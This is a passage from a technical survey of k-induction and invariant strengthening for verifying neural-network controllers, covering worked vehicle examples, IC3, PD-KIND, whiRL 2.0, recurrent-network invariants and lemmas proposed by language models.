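The lowest limit that k-induction can prove is 10 for k = 3, 8.5 for k = 4, about 8.17 for k = 5 and about 8.002 for k = 10. A user who can accept a limit slightly above 8 gets a proof at a moderate k.

### The limit p ≤ 8: no k works

For the exact limit, the inductive step is SAT for every k. At k = 1, the state p = 8, v = 1 leads to p = 9. For k ≥ 2, consider the run with distances

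dₜ = (8 − 8t/(k − 0.5))/2ᵗ for t = 0, 1, …, k

The bracket is positive for t < k − 0.5, which covers the k states from t = 0 to t = k − 1. It is negative at t = k, so the vehicle has passed 8. The run obeys the system's equations because it has the form (a + bt)/2ᵗ. It starts at p = 0 with speed 4 + 4/(k − 0.5), which is within the allowed range for every k ≥ 2.

For k = 2, the formula gives distances 8, 4/3 and −2/3, which correspond to positions 0, 20/3 and 26/3. The vehicle starts at 0 with speed 20/3 and reaches 20/3. For position 0, the policy outputs a speed of 2, which then moves the vehicle to 20/3 + 2 = 26/3, or about 8.67. The first two positions are acceptable, but the third is not.

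As k grows, the initial speed falls towards 4 and the vehicle passes position 8 later and by a smaller margin. Starting at p = 0 with a speed of exactly 4, its distance to position 8 is 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, never negative. The counterexamples therefore converge to a run with no violation, which is why the compactness argument for liveness does not apply to safety. Requiring distinct states does not rule out these counterexamples, because the position increases at every step.

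Tighter bounds on the individual variables are not enough. The real speed never exceeds 2, so a user could replace v ≤ 8 with v ≤ 2. For the limit 9, this saves one step, so k = 3 suffices. For the limit 8, it does not help, because dividing all distances and speeds in a counterexample by 4 gives another counterexample. For k = 2, the smaller version starts at p = 6 with speed 5/3 and passes through 7.67 to 8.17. The real vehicle passes position 6 and also travels at speeds around 5/3, but never both at once. A condition that links the two variables, p + 2v ≤ 8, excludes all of these starts.

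The overshoot is 4/((k − 0.5)2ᵏ), which is about 0.0000002 at k = 20. A solver that treats differences below one millionth as zero could miss the violation and return UNSAT. The user would then appear to have proved a true property with a rule that cannot prove it.

### Unreachable starting states

Both limits fail because the k acceptable states in the counterexample begin in a state the system never reaches. *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (2024) describes the same failure in hardware designs. The failure is so common in software that, according to *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants*, k-induction works only with additional invariants.

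A large enough k fixes this failure exactly when there is an upper limit on how many acceptable states can come before a bad one. For p ≤ 9 the limit is three, because a vehicle that starts too fast either crosses 9 within three steps or never crosses it. For p ≤ 8 there is no limit, because a vehicle that starts only slightly too fast can stay below 8 for any number of steps before crossing it.

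*Beyond k-induction* (Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a program in which an unreachable state can last for any number of rounds without causing an error. A variable s starts at 1, and the program reads a new input in each round of an endless loop. An error occurs if the input is 5 while s is greater than 5, which never happens in a real execution. But the inductive step can start with s = 6. Inputs from 1 to 4 then match none of the program's conditions, so s can stay at 6 for k rounds before an input of 5 triggers the error. Plain k-induction therefore fails for every k, and the tool stops at its maximum k with the answer "unknown".

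Here the distinct-states condition would help, since the run can only wait by repeating states. It doesn't help the vehicle, whose position keeps changing.

### Properties that leave out a needed variable

A solver can start in a harmful unreachable state only if that state satisfies the property. The property p ≤ 8 restricts position but not speed, so a vehicle at p = 7.9 with a speed of 3 satisfies it, even though the vehicle will pass 8 in the next step. A counterexample that starts in an unreachable state can therefore often also be explained by a variable missing from the property. Looking for that variable is useful because it shows what a stronger property would have to restrict.

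Raising k can partly make up for the omission if the variable can be inferred from consecutive states. Two successive positions determine the vehicle's speed between them, since v₁ = p₂ − p₁. Assuming that several positions are all between 0 and 9 therefore limits the speed, even though the property doesn't include it. In the program of Gadelha and colleagues, by contrast, the property "no error has occurred" does not restrict s, and any number of error-free rounds is compatible with s = 6.

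A variable can also be missing from the model's state. Aurora's 30 inputs do not include link capacity or the amount of competing traffic. Two networks with different capacities can produce the same window of measurements and then respond differently to the same action. The model has to allow both responses whenever those measurements occur, so it also allows sequences in which the capacity appears to change from one step to the next. A condition on the existing inputs may not rule this out. The modeller may have to add capacity as a state variable, with a transition relation that keeps it constant or limits how fast it changes.

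### Environment models that allow impossible responses

An over-approximated transition relation can cause a failure even if the first state is perfectly real. Suppose the person modelling the vehicle is unsure about its motor and allows an extra push w of up to 1/2 in each step:

p′ = p + v + w, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/2

If the real motor never gives such a push, p ≤ 9 still holds for the real vehicle. But in the model, a full push at every step takes the vehicle from the initial state through positions 0, 0.5, 3, 5.375, 7.125, 8.28, 9 and 9.5. The base case therefore fails at k = 8. The inductive step must be SAT for every smaller k, since otherwise k-induction would prove a property that is false in the model.

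No value of k can fix this, because k-induction proves statements about the model, and the model can reach 9.5. Raising k can help only if the impossible responses start from states that the model cannot reach, or if they cannot lead to a bad state after k acceptable states. Otherwise the modeller has to remove the impossible responses from the model.

Ruling out impossible inputs can be difficult because, as Eliyahu and colleagues point out, many solvers cannot express non-linear relations between inputs. The video streamer Pensieve, for example, receives both the throughput and the download time of past chunks, and each largely determines the other once the chunk's size is known. If the modeller left both inputs free, the solver could combine a short download time with a low throughput, which no real connection could produce for a chunk of that size. The researchers avoided the problem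 by fixing one of the two inputs in their queries, and they recommend that designers avoid redundant inputs.

Which cause explains a failed inductive step can depend on how the modeller defines the initial states. In Aurora's model, every state is initial, so no starting state is formally unreachable, but many combinations of its 30 measurements may be impossible on any real network. A counterexample that starts from one of these combinations looks like a genuine violation in the model, but the fault lies in the choice of I and S. A narrow set I that leaves out some real starting conditions would be worse, because the base case could then miss real violations.

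### Timeouts

A timeout is different from a failed inductive step. When the query is SAT, the solver returns concrete numbers for k + 1 states. When the solver reaches its time limit, it returns no states, and the query may be SAT or UNSAT. Amir and colleagues treat a timeout as a third outcome of their procedure, alongside refutation and proof.

"The proof failed at k = 4" could mean that k = 4 is provably too small, or that the proof would have worked with more computing time. For the vehicle with the limit 9, k = 4 is large enough for a proof, but a solver could still time out before finding it. Raising k after a timeout usually makes the query harder because it adds another copy of the network. A faster solver, tighter bounds on the inputs or a smaller network is more likely to help.

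### Telling the causes apart

The alternating procedure raises k after every SAT answer and ignores the counterexample. Gadelha and colleagues criticise this, because plain k-induction treats every counterexample from the inductive step as spurious even when it is the end of a real violation. A user can learn more by examining it in the following order:

1. Check that the solver returned a sequence of states. If it ran out of time, the inductive step remains undecided.
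2. Compare each transition with the real system or a detailed simulator. If the environment could not have responded as the sequence requires, the transition relation is too permissive.
3. If every transition is possible, try to reach the first state from an initial state. If this succeeds, the property is false, and joining the two runs gives a complete violation.
4. If no such run turns up, look for variables with unusual values, or unusual combinations of values, that the property does not restrict.

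Gadelha and colleagues automate the search for a connecting run. Their method keeps the counterexample from the inductive step and, at the next k, checks whether a run from an initial state reaches the counterexample's first state. The two searches approach each other, so the tool needs only about half as many steps to find a violation. In a faulty version of their program, where the error requires only s ≥ 5, the violation is at least five rounds from the initial state, and plain k-induction has to search that whole distance.

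This check is weaker on real-valued states. The solver returns one exact combination of numbers, and a forward search may miss it but reach nearby states that also lead to a violation. Searching for any state in a small region around the first state would be more informative, but the user would then have to check that the state found leads to a violation. If a forward search finds nothing within k steps, the state could still be reachable in more. To prove it unreachable, we need an invariant that excludes it.

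The third test can also show that the property is too strong. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), a study of spacecraft docking, found that counterexamples to properties such as steadily decreasing distance clustered in a cone-shaped region where the craft has to make more elaborate manoeuvres. If real flights pass through such a region, neither a larger k nor an invariant will help, and the property has to change.

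Comparing counterexamples for several values of k also helps. If they start in similar places and exceed the limit by less and less, as with the vehicle and p ≤ 8, a larger k will probably fail in the same way. This is only a rule of thumb, because a solver can return any counterexample, which may not show the pattern.

### What each additional step costs

Even when a larger k would work, the solver may not be able to handle the resulting query. For any one pattern of zero and non-zero ReLU outputs, a query with linear conditions is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2ᵏⁿ for k copies of a network with n ReLUs. For the 48-neuron Aurora network, each additional copy multiplies that maximum by 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

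These figures are upper bounds for a search that tries every pattern, and solvers usually examine far fewer. If the solver can tell from the bounds on a neuron's inputs that its weighted sum is always positive or always negative, it doesn't need to split that neuron into cases. The vehicle's property p ≤ 8 is an extreme example. It guarantees that 2 − p/4 is never negative in the k acceptable states, so no ReLU that affects the result needs a split and the whole inductive step is one linear program. The query takes little computation for every k, but no k gives a proof.

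For p ≤ 9, each ReLU can output either zero or a positive value, but the ReLUs depend on each other. The vehicle never moves backwards, so once it reaches 8, the policy's output stays at zero. At k = 4, three ReLUs affect the final position. Only four of their eight combinations can occur, and only the one with three positive outputs could lead to a violation. At k = 10, only ten of the 512 combinations can occur.

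Amir and colleagues use both effects in whiRL 2.0, which tightens the bounds on each neuron and links consecutive copies of the network through the sliding window. Five unconnected copies of the Aurora network would have 150 free inputs. Linking them reduces this to 42, because the first copy has 30 and each later copy adds only three. The number of ReLUs stays the same, but their inputs are far more constrained.

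The timings that Eliyahu and colleagues report for whiRL 1.0 show how little the number of neurons says about the difficulty of a query. They checked two liveness properties on the same Aurora network, using one processor thread:

- For the property that the controller eventually changes its rate under excellent conditions, the tool found no violation up to k = 10, and the queries took seconds. Ten copies contain 480 ReLUs.
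- The property that the controller eventually slows down under heavy losses is the one whose queries went from seconds at k = 3 to hours at k = 8 and then timed out at k = 9, with 432 ReLUs.

The easier query fixes every sending ratio at 1 and requires an output of exactly 0, whereas the harder one allows any sending ratio of 2 or more and any non-negative output. The narrower ranges probably let the solver settle many more neurons without splitting them, although Eliyahu and colleagues do not report how many.

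Even on the harder query, the solver's running time stayed far below the theoretical limit. Eight copies have 2³⁸⁴ possible patterns, but the solver finished in hours. From k = 3 to k = 8, the number of patterns grew by a factor of 2²⁴⁰, while the running time grew by a factor of less than 100,000. That growth in running time is still steep enough to rule out large values of k in practice.

These times are for queries that search for a loop. A run that repeats after two steps must have a window of the form x, y, x, y and so on, which leaves very few free measurements. The proof query has no such restriction, so it may take longer at the same k.

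### Whether exponential time is unavoidable

ReLU verification is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed violation quickly, and a polynomial-time method for finding violations would give one for every problem in NP. NP-completeness does not prove that every method needs exponential time. The figure 2ᵏⁿ comes from counting patterns, and a better algorithm could need fewer steps.

Until recently, researchers could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to support a stronger claim, that verifying k copies of a network must take exponential time. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, so it can no longer support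 that claim. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

The refutation does not supply a fast verifier either. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Translating a query about a ReLU network, with its weights written in binary, may also create too many. The post also stresses that results derived from the hypothesis are not automatically false, so exponential time may still be necessary for ReLU queries.

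The new algorithm makes no difference to present-day solvers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

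## Strengthening the property when the inductive step fails

k-induction cannot prove that the vehicle in the last section stays at or below position 8, because the property p ≤ 8 leaves the speed unrestricted. The usual repair is to prove something stronger. A strengthening is a further condition, chosen so that the property and the condition together are inductive. The inductive step then assumes more about each state, but it also has more to prove about the next one.

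### The repaired vehicle proof

The vehicle starts at p = 0 and v = 0 and follows p′ = p + v and v′ = ReLU(2 − p/4). The added condition is

0 ≤ v ≤ (8 − p)/2

In words, the speed is at most half the remaining distance d = 8 − p. Ordinary induction, with k = 1, now needs three checks:

- **Initial state.** Here d = 8 and v = 0, and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 4.
- **Transitions.** Suppose 0 ≤ v ≤ d/2. Then d is not negative, so the policy outputs v′ = d/4. The new distance is d′ = d − v, which is at least d/2. Half of d′ is therefore at least d/4, which gives 0 ≤ v′ ≤ d′/2.
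- **Property.** Since (8 − p)/2 ≥ v ≥ 0, the position is at most 8.

So p ≤ 8 holds at every time step. The check needs only one copy of the policy, but without the condition no number of copies would be enough.

No weaker condition would work. The distances follow (a + bt)/2ᵗ, where a = d and b = d − 2v for a run that starts at distance d and speed v. If v is greater than d/2, then b is negative, so the vehicle eventually passes 8. A valid strengthening must therefore exclude every state this one excludes, and it may exclude more as long as it keeps all the reachable states.

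Jovanović and Dutertre strengthen the property in their two-variable example in the same way. Each step adds y to x and then halves y, and the property is x < 1. They add the condition x + 2y ≤ 1. Each step leaves x + 2y unchanged, because x′ + 2y′ = (x + y) + y.

A proved invariant is also useful in other proofs. Every reachable state satisfies it, so the solver may assume it at all k + 1 states of another inductive step, or at all k states of a liveness query.

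### Reading the counterexample

The simplest way to strengthen the property is by hand. The user works out why the real system could not be in the counterexample's first state, writes a condition that excludes this state and others like it, adds the condition to the property, and runs the inductive step again.

For p ≤ 8, the solver might return p = 8 and v = 1, where the vehicle is at the limit and still moving. An obvious response is to exclude every state that passes 8 in the next step, which means requiring v ≤ d. This is not yet inductive, because p = 4 and v = 4 satisfies it but leads to p = 8 and v = 1. Excluding every state that passes 8 within two steps gives v ≤ 3d/4. Three steps give v ≤ 2d/3, four give v ≤ 5d/8, and t steps give

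v ≤ (t + 1)d/(2t)

These limits approach d/2 but never reach it. A person may spot the pattern and try d/2 directly, but a program that excludes only the states it has already shown to be harmful would run forever. The success of automated methods therefore depends on how well they generalise from each counterexample.

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a smaller example in which x and y both start at 1. Each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y, and the goal is to prove y ≥ 1. The inductive step fails at x = −1, y = 1 because the property does not restrict the sign of x. The condition x ≥ 0 excludes this counterexample and is inductive on its own, so the user can prove it first and then use it to prove y ≥ 1.

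In a second version, each step replaces both variables with x + y. The condition x ≥ 0 is no longer inductive by itself, since y could be negative. It is inductive if we also assume y ≥ 1, the property we want to prove. We can assume this without circular reasoning because both conditions hold initially and, whenever both hold in one state, both hold in the next.

Some conditions have to be found together. Suppose x, y and z all start at 1, and each step sets x′ = x + z, y′ = y + x and z′ = z + x. To prove y ≥ 1 by induction, we need x ≥ 0. Proving x ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0, and proving z ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. Neither new condition is inductive without the other, even if we assume y ≥ 1, so a method that must prove each condition before adding the next can't start with either.

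### Searching a template

A template is a condition of a fixed form with some numbers unspecified. For the vehicle, a natural template is v ≥ 0 and v ≤ c(8 − p), where c is unknown. The search picks a value of c, uses the solver to check whether the resulting condition is inductive and implies the property, and adjusts c if either check fails.

At the highest permitted speed, cd, the next distance is (1 − c)d and the next speed is d/4. Induction therefore requires d/4 ≤ c(1 − c)d, or c(1 − c) ≥ 1/4, which is true only for c = 1/2. A binary search between 0 and 1 tests this value first. A search between 0 and 0.9 approaches 1/2 but never tests it exactly.

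The search is much easier for the looser property p ≤ 9. With the template v ≤ c(9 − p), a similar calculation gives c(1 − c) ≥ 2/9, so every c from 1/3 to 2/3 works. Plain k-induction also works for this property at k = 4. If a looser property is acceptable, it is probably worth trying before looking for a better template.

A failed check doesn't always show which way to adjust c, so the search needs some way to tell whether c is too low or too high. For p ≤ 9, c = 0.2 and c = 0.8 both fail the induction check. At c = 0.2, the condition excludes the vehicle's real second state, p = 0 and v = 2, so c has to rise. At c = 0.8, a counterexample starts from p = 0 and v = 7.2, a state the vehicle never reaches, so c has to fall.

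The solver cannot find c on its own, because an ordinary query cannot express the condition that a single c works for all states. Search tools therefore fix c first and make one solver call per candidate. The binary search for bounds in Amir and colleagues' whiRL 2.0 works this way.

Counterexamples can narrow the choice of coefficients in a new condition. Bradley's template for two variables is ax + by + c ≥ 0, with a, b and c unknown. The counterexample x = −1, y = 1 must violate the new condition, so −a + b + c < 0. Setting a = 1 and b = c = 0 satisfies this constraint and gives the condition x ≥ 0.

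### Blocking counterexamples one at a time

IC3 automates counterexample-guided strengthening for digital circuits, where each state assigns true or false to a finite list of variables. Bradley (2011) introduced the algorithm in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*. His earlier method looked for an inductive condition that excluded a given counterexample, and it sometimes searched for a long time because no such condition existed. IC3 initially accepts conditions that hold for a limited number of steps.

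The algorithm keeps a list of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₘ. F₀ is the set of initial states. Each Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually some unreachable ones. No set in the list contains a bad state, and every successor of a state in Fᵢ lies in Fᵢ₊₁. The main loop is as follows:

1. Ask the solver whether any state in the last set, Fₘ, has a bad successor.
2. If the solver returns such a state s, find the latest set Fᵢ from which no other state leads to s. The system then cannot reach s within i + 1 steps.
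3. Generalise. The condition "not s" is a clause, a list of alternatives such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or …". Drop alternatives for as long as the clause still holds initially and survives a step from Fᵢ. Add the shortened clause to every set up to Fᵢ₊₁.
4. If s is still in Fₘ, some state t in a later set leads to it. Deal with t in the same way, and then return to s. If this chain of predecessors arrives at an initial state, the property is false and the chain is a real violation.
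5. Once no state in Fₘ has a bad successor, add a new set Fₘ₊₁ and copy forward every clause that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring sets are now equal, no transition leaves them, and the algorithm has found an inductive strengthening.

The third step accounts for most of the algorithm's progress because it excludes many states at once. In a circuit with 100 variables, excluding a single state removes one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, while a clause with only five alternatives left removes 2⁹⁵. Copying clauses forward as a group also handles conditions that depend on each other, as in the example with x, y and z. The algorithm always ends on a finite system because the sets grow along the list until two neighbours are equal, and they can grow only finitely many times.

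k-induction solves a few large queries, whereas IC3 solves many small ones that each cover a single transition. Bradley reports that a typical run on a non-trivial problem makes tens of thousands of queries and produces hundreds or thousands of intermediate conditions. The tool came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, using a solver that he called decidedly out of date.

According to V K and colleagues, methods that compute strengthenings, such as IC3, have mostly replaced k-induction. They argue that properties are rarely k-inductive as written, and that nobody has a good way to guess the right k for those that could be.

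K-induction can be combined with IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), although Bradley advised against using IC3 to strengthen k-induction. He argued that k-induction would remove mainly the states with short chains of predecessors, which are the easiest for IC3 to generalise. Beyer and Dangl (2019) nevertheless combined them for software in *Software Verification with PDR*, building an IC3-style generator that supplies extra invariants to k-induction.

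### Combining blocking with a larger k

Property-directed k-induction (PD-KIND) puts k-induction inside the IC3 loop and works on real-valued states. Jovanović and Dutertre presented it in 2016, and *Advanced Symbolic Analysis Tools for Fault-Tolerant Integrated Distributed Systems* (Dutertre, Jovanović and Navas, 2018) gives the full algorithm.

In one of the 2016 examples, a larger k makes the proof succeed without strengthening the property. At each step x becomes (3x + 2y)/5, and y takes any new value strictly between −1 and 1. Both start at 0, and the property is −1 < x < 1. Ordinary induction fails because the inductive step allows a first state with y = 10. At k = 2 the proof succeeds, since the second state's y comes from a transition and must lie between −1 and 1. Adding −1 < y < 1 to the property would also make the proof succeed at k = 1, but the tool would have to find that condition.

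PD-KIND keeps a set of lemmas, which are conditions that hold for at least the first n steps. Each lemma is paired with a harmful region, a set of states that it excludes and from which the system can reach a violation. At first n is 0, the only lemma is the property itself, and its harmful region is the set of bad states. In each round the tool picks a k between 1 and n + 1 and takes the lemmas in turn:

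1. It asks whether k consecutive states that satisfy all the lemmas can lead to a state that violates this one. If they cannot, the lemma survives the round.
2. If they can, it asks whether k such states can lead into the lemma's harmful region. If so, it computes a region of starting states with this outcome and looks for a run from an initial state into that region. Finding one refutes the property. Otherwise the tool learns a new lemma that excludes the region.
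3. If the harmful region is out of reach, only the lemma is in trouble. The tool computes a region of starting states from which the lemma fails and checks whether the system can reach it. If it can, the lemma is false at some later step, and the tool replaces it with a weaker one that excludes only the harmful region. If no run reaches the region within n steps, the tool strengthens the lemma to exclude it.

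If every lemma survives a round, the lemmas together are k-inductive, which proves the property. Otherwise n increases and a new round begins. The searches for runs from an initial state use one-step queries, as in IC3, so only the induction queries link several steps.

Dutertre and colleagues illustrate how to compute regions with a real variable x that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step. The property is that x is at most 0 or at least 1 (their text prints the first inequality the wrong way round). Induction fails at x = −0.5, which leads to 0.5. The tool generalises from this point to the whole interval −1 < x < 0, because excluding only −0.5 would leave other failures such as −0.4. It confirms that the system is outside the interval at the start and after one step, and extracts the lemma x ≥ 0 from those two checks. With this lemma the property is inductive.

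PD-KIND may not terminate on infinite systems. Dutertre and colleagues prove that it finishes on any property that is k-inductive for some k, if it keeps trying larger values of k and its method for extracting lemmas can produce only finitely many different ones per query. The vehicle's limit of 8 is not k-inductive for any k, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that PD-KIND will finish on it, although the tool might still find the right lemma.

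In the 2016 experiments, PD-KIND solved 987 of 1,068 problems within 20 minutes each, while three rival tools solved 973, 965 and 948. Allowing k to exceed 1 helped only a little. The same program restricted to k = 1 solved 979 problems, and on three of the problem sets it solved more than the full version. The problems came from fault-tolerant protocols, control software and similar sources, and none involved neural networks. Dutertre and colleagues add that a small k tends to work better when the transition relation is complex, which is a reason to expect modest values of k for learned controllers.

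### When the transition contains a neural network

A strengthening that works at k = 1 needs fewer copies of the network in the query: one if the conditions involve only the network's inputs, and two if they also involve its outputs. For the 48-neuron Aurora network, that is 48 or 96 ReLUs, instead of 288 for a safety step at k = 5. But the solver has to check the candidate over its entire region, and if the region is large, few neurons have a fixed sign and the search splits into many cases.

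In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) split the induction check into smaller queries to make it faster. Their algorithm finds the intermediate conditions that connect these queries. In their case studies, checks that had taken hours or timed out finished in seconds. The user still has to supply the candidate invariant.

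Generalising a counterexample is also harder than in a circuit. A state of 30 real numbers can't be generalised by dropping literals from a clause, and excluding a single point leaves all its neighbours. One solution is to record which ReLUs output zero in the counterexample and keep that pattern fixed. If the remaining conditions are linear, the starting states that lead to a violation under this pattern form a flat-sided region, and the tool can try to exclude the whole region at once. For the vehicle at p = 8 and v = 1, the region is every state with p ≤ 8 and p + v > 8.

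But the number of patterns can be enormous, and one region may cover only a small fraction of the harmful states. Computing a region also requires eliminating the environment's possible responses from the inequalities, which can multiply the number of inequalities. PD-KIND also needs a solver that returns a reusable condition explaining each UNSAT answer. Neural-network verifiers generally return a single point for SAT and at most a proof for UNSAT, so a tool builder would have to add ways to generalise the point to a region and the UNSAT answer to a reusable condition.

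IC3 can make tens of thousands of queries on a circuit because each one is trivial to solve. If each query contained a policy and took ten seconds, 20,000 of them would take more than two days. This is probably why Amir and colleagues search over a few bounds and why Zhou and Tripakis start from a given candidate.

Another approach is to train a second neural network to serve as the invariant. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a research programme that trains such networks on sampled behaviour and then uses a solver to check them against the full model.

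### Invariants for recurrent networks

A template search has worked on networks with a few hundred neurons, in a setting close to repeated calls of a policy. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a voice recording, one element at a time. It has memory units that store values from one step for use in the next, so a verifier faces the same choice between unrolling the network and finding an invariant. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, chose invariants that bound each memory unit as a function of the time step t:

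α(t − 1) ≤ memory value at step t ≤ β(t − 1)

The paper's toy network adds each input to its memory, applies a ReLU, outputs the result and stores it as the new memory. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the property to prove is that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps. The candidate invariant is that the memory is at most 3(t − 1) at the start of step t. It holds at t = 1, where the memory is 0. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 during the first five steps.

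The tool, RnnVerify, carries out this argument with ordinary verification queries:

1. It replaces each memory unit with an input neuron and adds one more input for the time t. The result is a network without memory, almost the same size as the original.
2. It picks values for α and β. With one memory unit, a binary search is enough. When several units in a layer influence each other, a change to one bound can invalidate another, so the tool uses an optimisation solver to choose all the bounds together.
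3. It asks Marabou whether the bounds can fail at step t + 1 if they hold at step t.
4. If they cannot, it assumes the bounds and asks Marabou whether the network can violate the property. UNSAT proves the property. After a SAT answer, the tool tightens the bounds and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

Jacoby and colleagues first compared RnnVerify with an existing tool that unrolls the network. On a small network and a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. They then trained six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each. For 25 voice samples and every sequence length from 2 to 20, they asked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 could make the runner-up speaker score at least as high as the top one.

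RnnVerify proved that this was impossible in 1,919 of the 2,850 cases, or 67 percent. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. In the other 931 cases, either the network is vulnerable or the template is too crude, and the result doesn't show which. About 85 percent of the running time went into checking whether candidate bounds were invariants, so a faster solver would reduce the running time.

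These results differ from a proof about a policy for unlimited time in two ways. The inputs came from a fixed recording with small disturbances, so the network's output never affected its next input, and every query had a maximum number of steps. A bound that grows with t eventually exceeds any fixed limit, and Jacoby and colleagues found that the tool proved fewer cases for longer sequences. For unlimited time, the template would need a constant bound, as in the vehicle's condition, which does not include t.

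### Lemmas proposed by language models

A language model can also propose candidates. A solver checks them, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) tested this on 109 hardware verification tasks, each a circuit description with one property. They created some of the tasks by rewriting short C programs as circuits.

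The prompt contains the design, the property and up to four worked examples. A checker then keeps the model's lemmas that are inductive at k = 1 or have no counterexample in the first 30 steps, and discards the rest. Starting with the inductive ones, it adds the lemmas to the property one at a time and tests after each addition whether the whole conjunction is inductive. This may miss a combination that would have worked, because the checker never tries most subsets.

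In the simpler of two set-ups, a model gave up to five answers to the same prompt. In the agentic set-up, it made up to seven attempts and was told after each one which of its lemmas had held. Together, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved 90 tasks in the simpler set-up and 98 in the agentic one. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best single model, solving 88 and 94. In its agentic runs, about one lemma in five was false or unreadable to the checker.

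Some of these tasks, or close variants of them, were worked examples in the prompts. The combined success rate on the remaining tasks was 84 percent. Peled and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the circuits may have been in the models' training data, although they know of no published lemmas for those circuits.

The method was compared with three established verification tools on 31 harder tasks, chosen because at least one of those tools had failed to finish within ten minutes. With an hour per task, the language models together solved 27, the commercial tool JasperGold solved 25, and the other two tools solved 13 each. Choosing tasks this way puts the established tools at a disadvantage, and the 27 combines the best results of several models. Only one task was solved by a language model but by none of the three tools. In other cases the established tools did better. rIC3, an open-source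 descendant of IC3, verified a 64-entry buffer in 0.03 seconds, while the language models needed about seven minutes.

Contrary to the logic of IC3, the models did worse when the feedback included counterexamples, possibly because the messages became much longer. The models seem to have worked mainly from the design's source code. There is less to read in a policy because its weights have no names or comments, although the environment model and the property are still legible.

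Checking lemmas took 80 percent of the computing time even for circuits, and adding a neural network to every query would probably raise that share. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) also prompts language models for auxiliary lemmas, but for functional programs and recursively defined data. Neither study tested a neural policy.

### What a search for invariants cannot guarantee

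Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely its set of reachable states. But for many kinds of infinite-state systems, no algorithm can decide safety in every case, so no algorithm can always find an invariant when one exists. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that this limit applies to systems with ReLU controllers, because whether they can reach a given set of states is undecidable even when the plant is trivial.

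Search tools look for invariants of a particular form. In *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016) point out that a safe system may have no invariant of that form. In their example, x starts at 1 and y at 2, and each step adds y to x and 1 to y. The property x > 0 always holds, and adding y > 0 makes it inductive, but no condition on x alone is enough to prove it by induction. They prove that the search is decidable for some logical languages and undecidable for others.

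The question took longer to settle for conditions made of linear inequalities, like the vehicle's. Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some set bounded by linear inequalities will serve as an invariant, but his proof needed a non-linear constraint in the program. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, obtained a similar result for logical combinations of linear conditions over the integers. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (2026) proves that the problem is undecidable even for deterministic programs with linear arithmetic and six variables, over the integers or the rationals.

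If a suitable set of inequalities exists, a program that tests every candidate in turn will still eventually find it, a point also made in the 2026 proof. But while the search is running, the user can't tell whether it will ever succeed, so it is never safe to give up. If the number of inequalities is fixed in advance, whether a suitable set exists becomes decidable, according to *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022). The calculation that left c = 1/2 as the only option for the vehicle is a small example.

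Whatever its source, a strengthening must hold in every reachable state, and testing can easily miss an exception. In the real run of the vehicle, p + 2v equals 8 − 8/2ᵗ after t steps, so the condition p + 2v ≤ 7.999 holds for the first 12 steps and fails at the 13th. This condition would exclude every harmful starting state, but no proof can use it because it also excludes states that the vehicle visits.

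This requirement is especially restrictive for Aurora. Every state in its model is initial, so an inductive invariant has to contain all of S and a strengthening cannot exclude any state. The modeller has to justify a smaller set of initial states before any added condition can help.

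## Experiments on networking controllers: what whiRL 2.0 proved

Since no strengthening can help with Aurora's model, a proof has to use the property as it stands. In 2021 Amir and colleagues published two such proofs, obtained with whiRL 2.0. They also applied the tool to Pensieve, the video streamer, and to DeepRM, a learned scheduler that assigns a computing cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs. Only the Aurora proofs depend on k-induction; the Pensieve and DeepRM results concern a single call of the network.

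### How the tool works

whiRL 2.0 is a Python framework that builds queries and passes them to Marabou. It treats the solver as a black box, so another solver could take Marabou's place. The researchers kept the network loader and the bounded model checking of whiRL 1.0 and added three modules. One builds k-induction queries, one searches for bounds that they call invariants, and one removes chosen input fields from a query. The code and the original experiments are public, in the repository *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021).

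The tool alternates bounded model checking with the proof query, raising k each time. To keep the unrolled queries manageable, it tightens the bounds on individual neurons. The paper doesn't describe the procedure in detail, but its small example network is enough to show the idea. This network has inputs x and y, and its two hidden neurons compute

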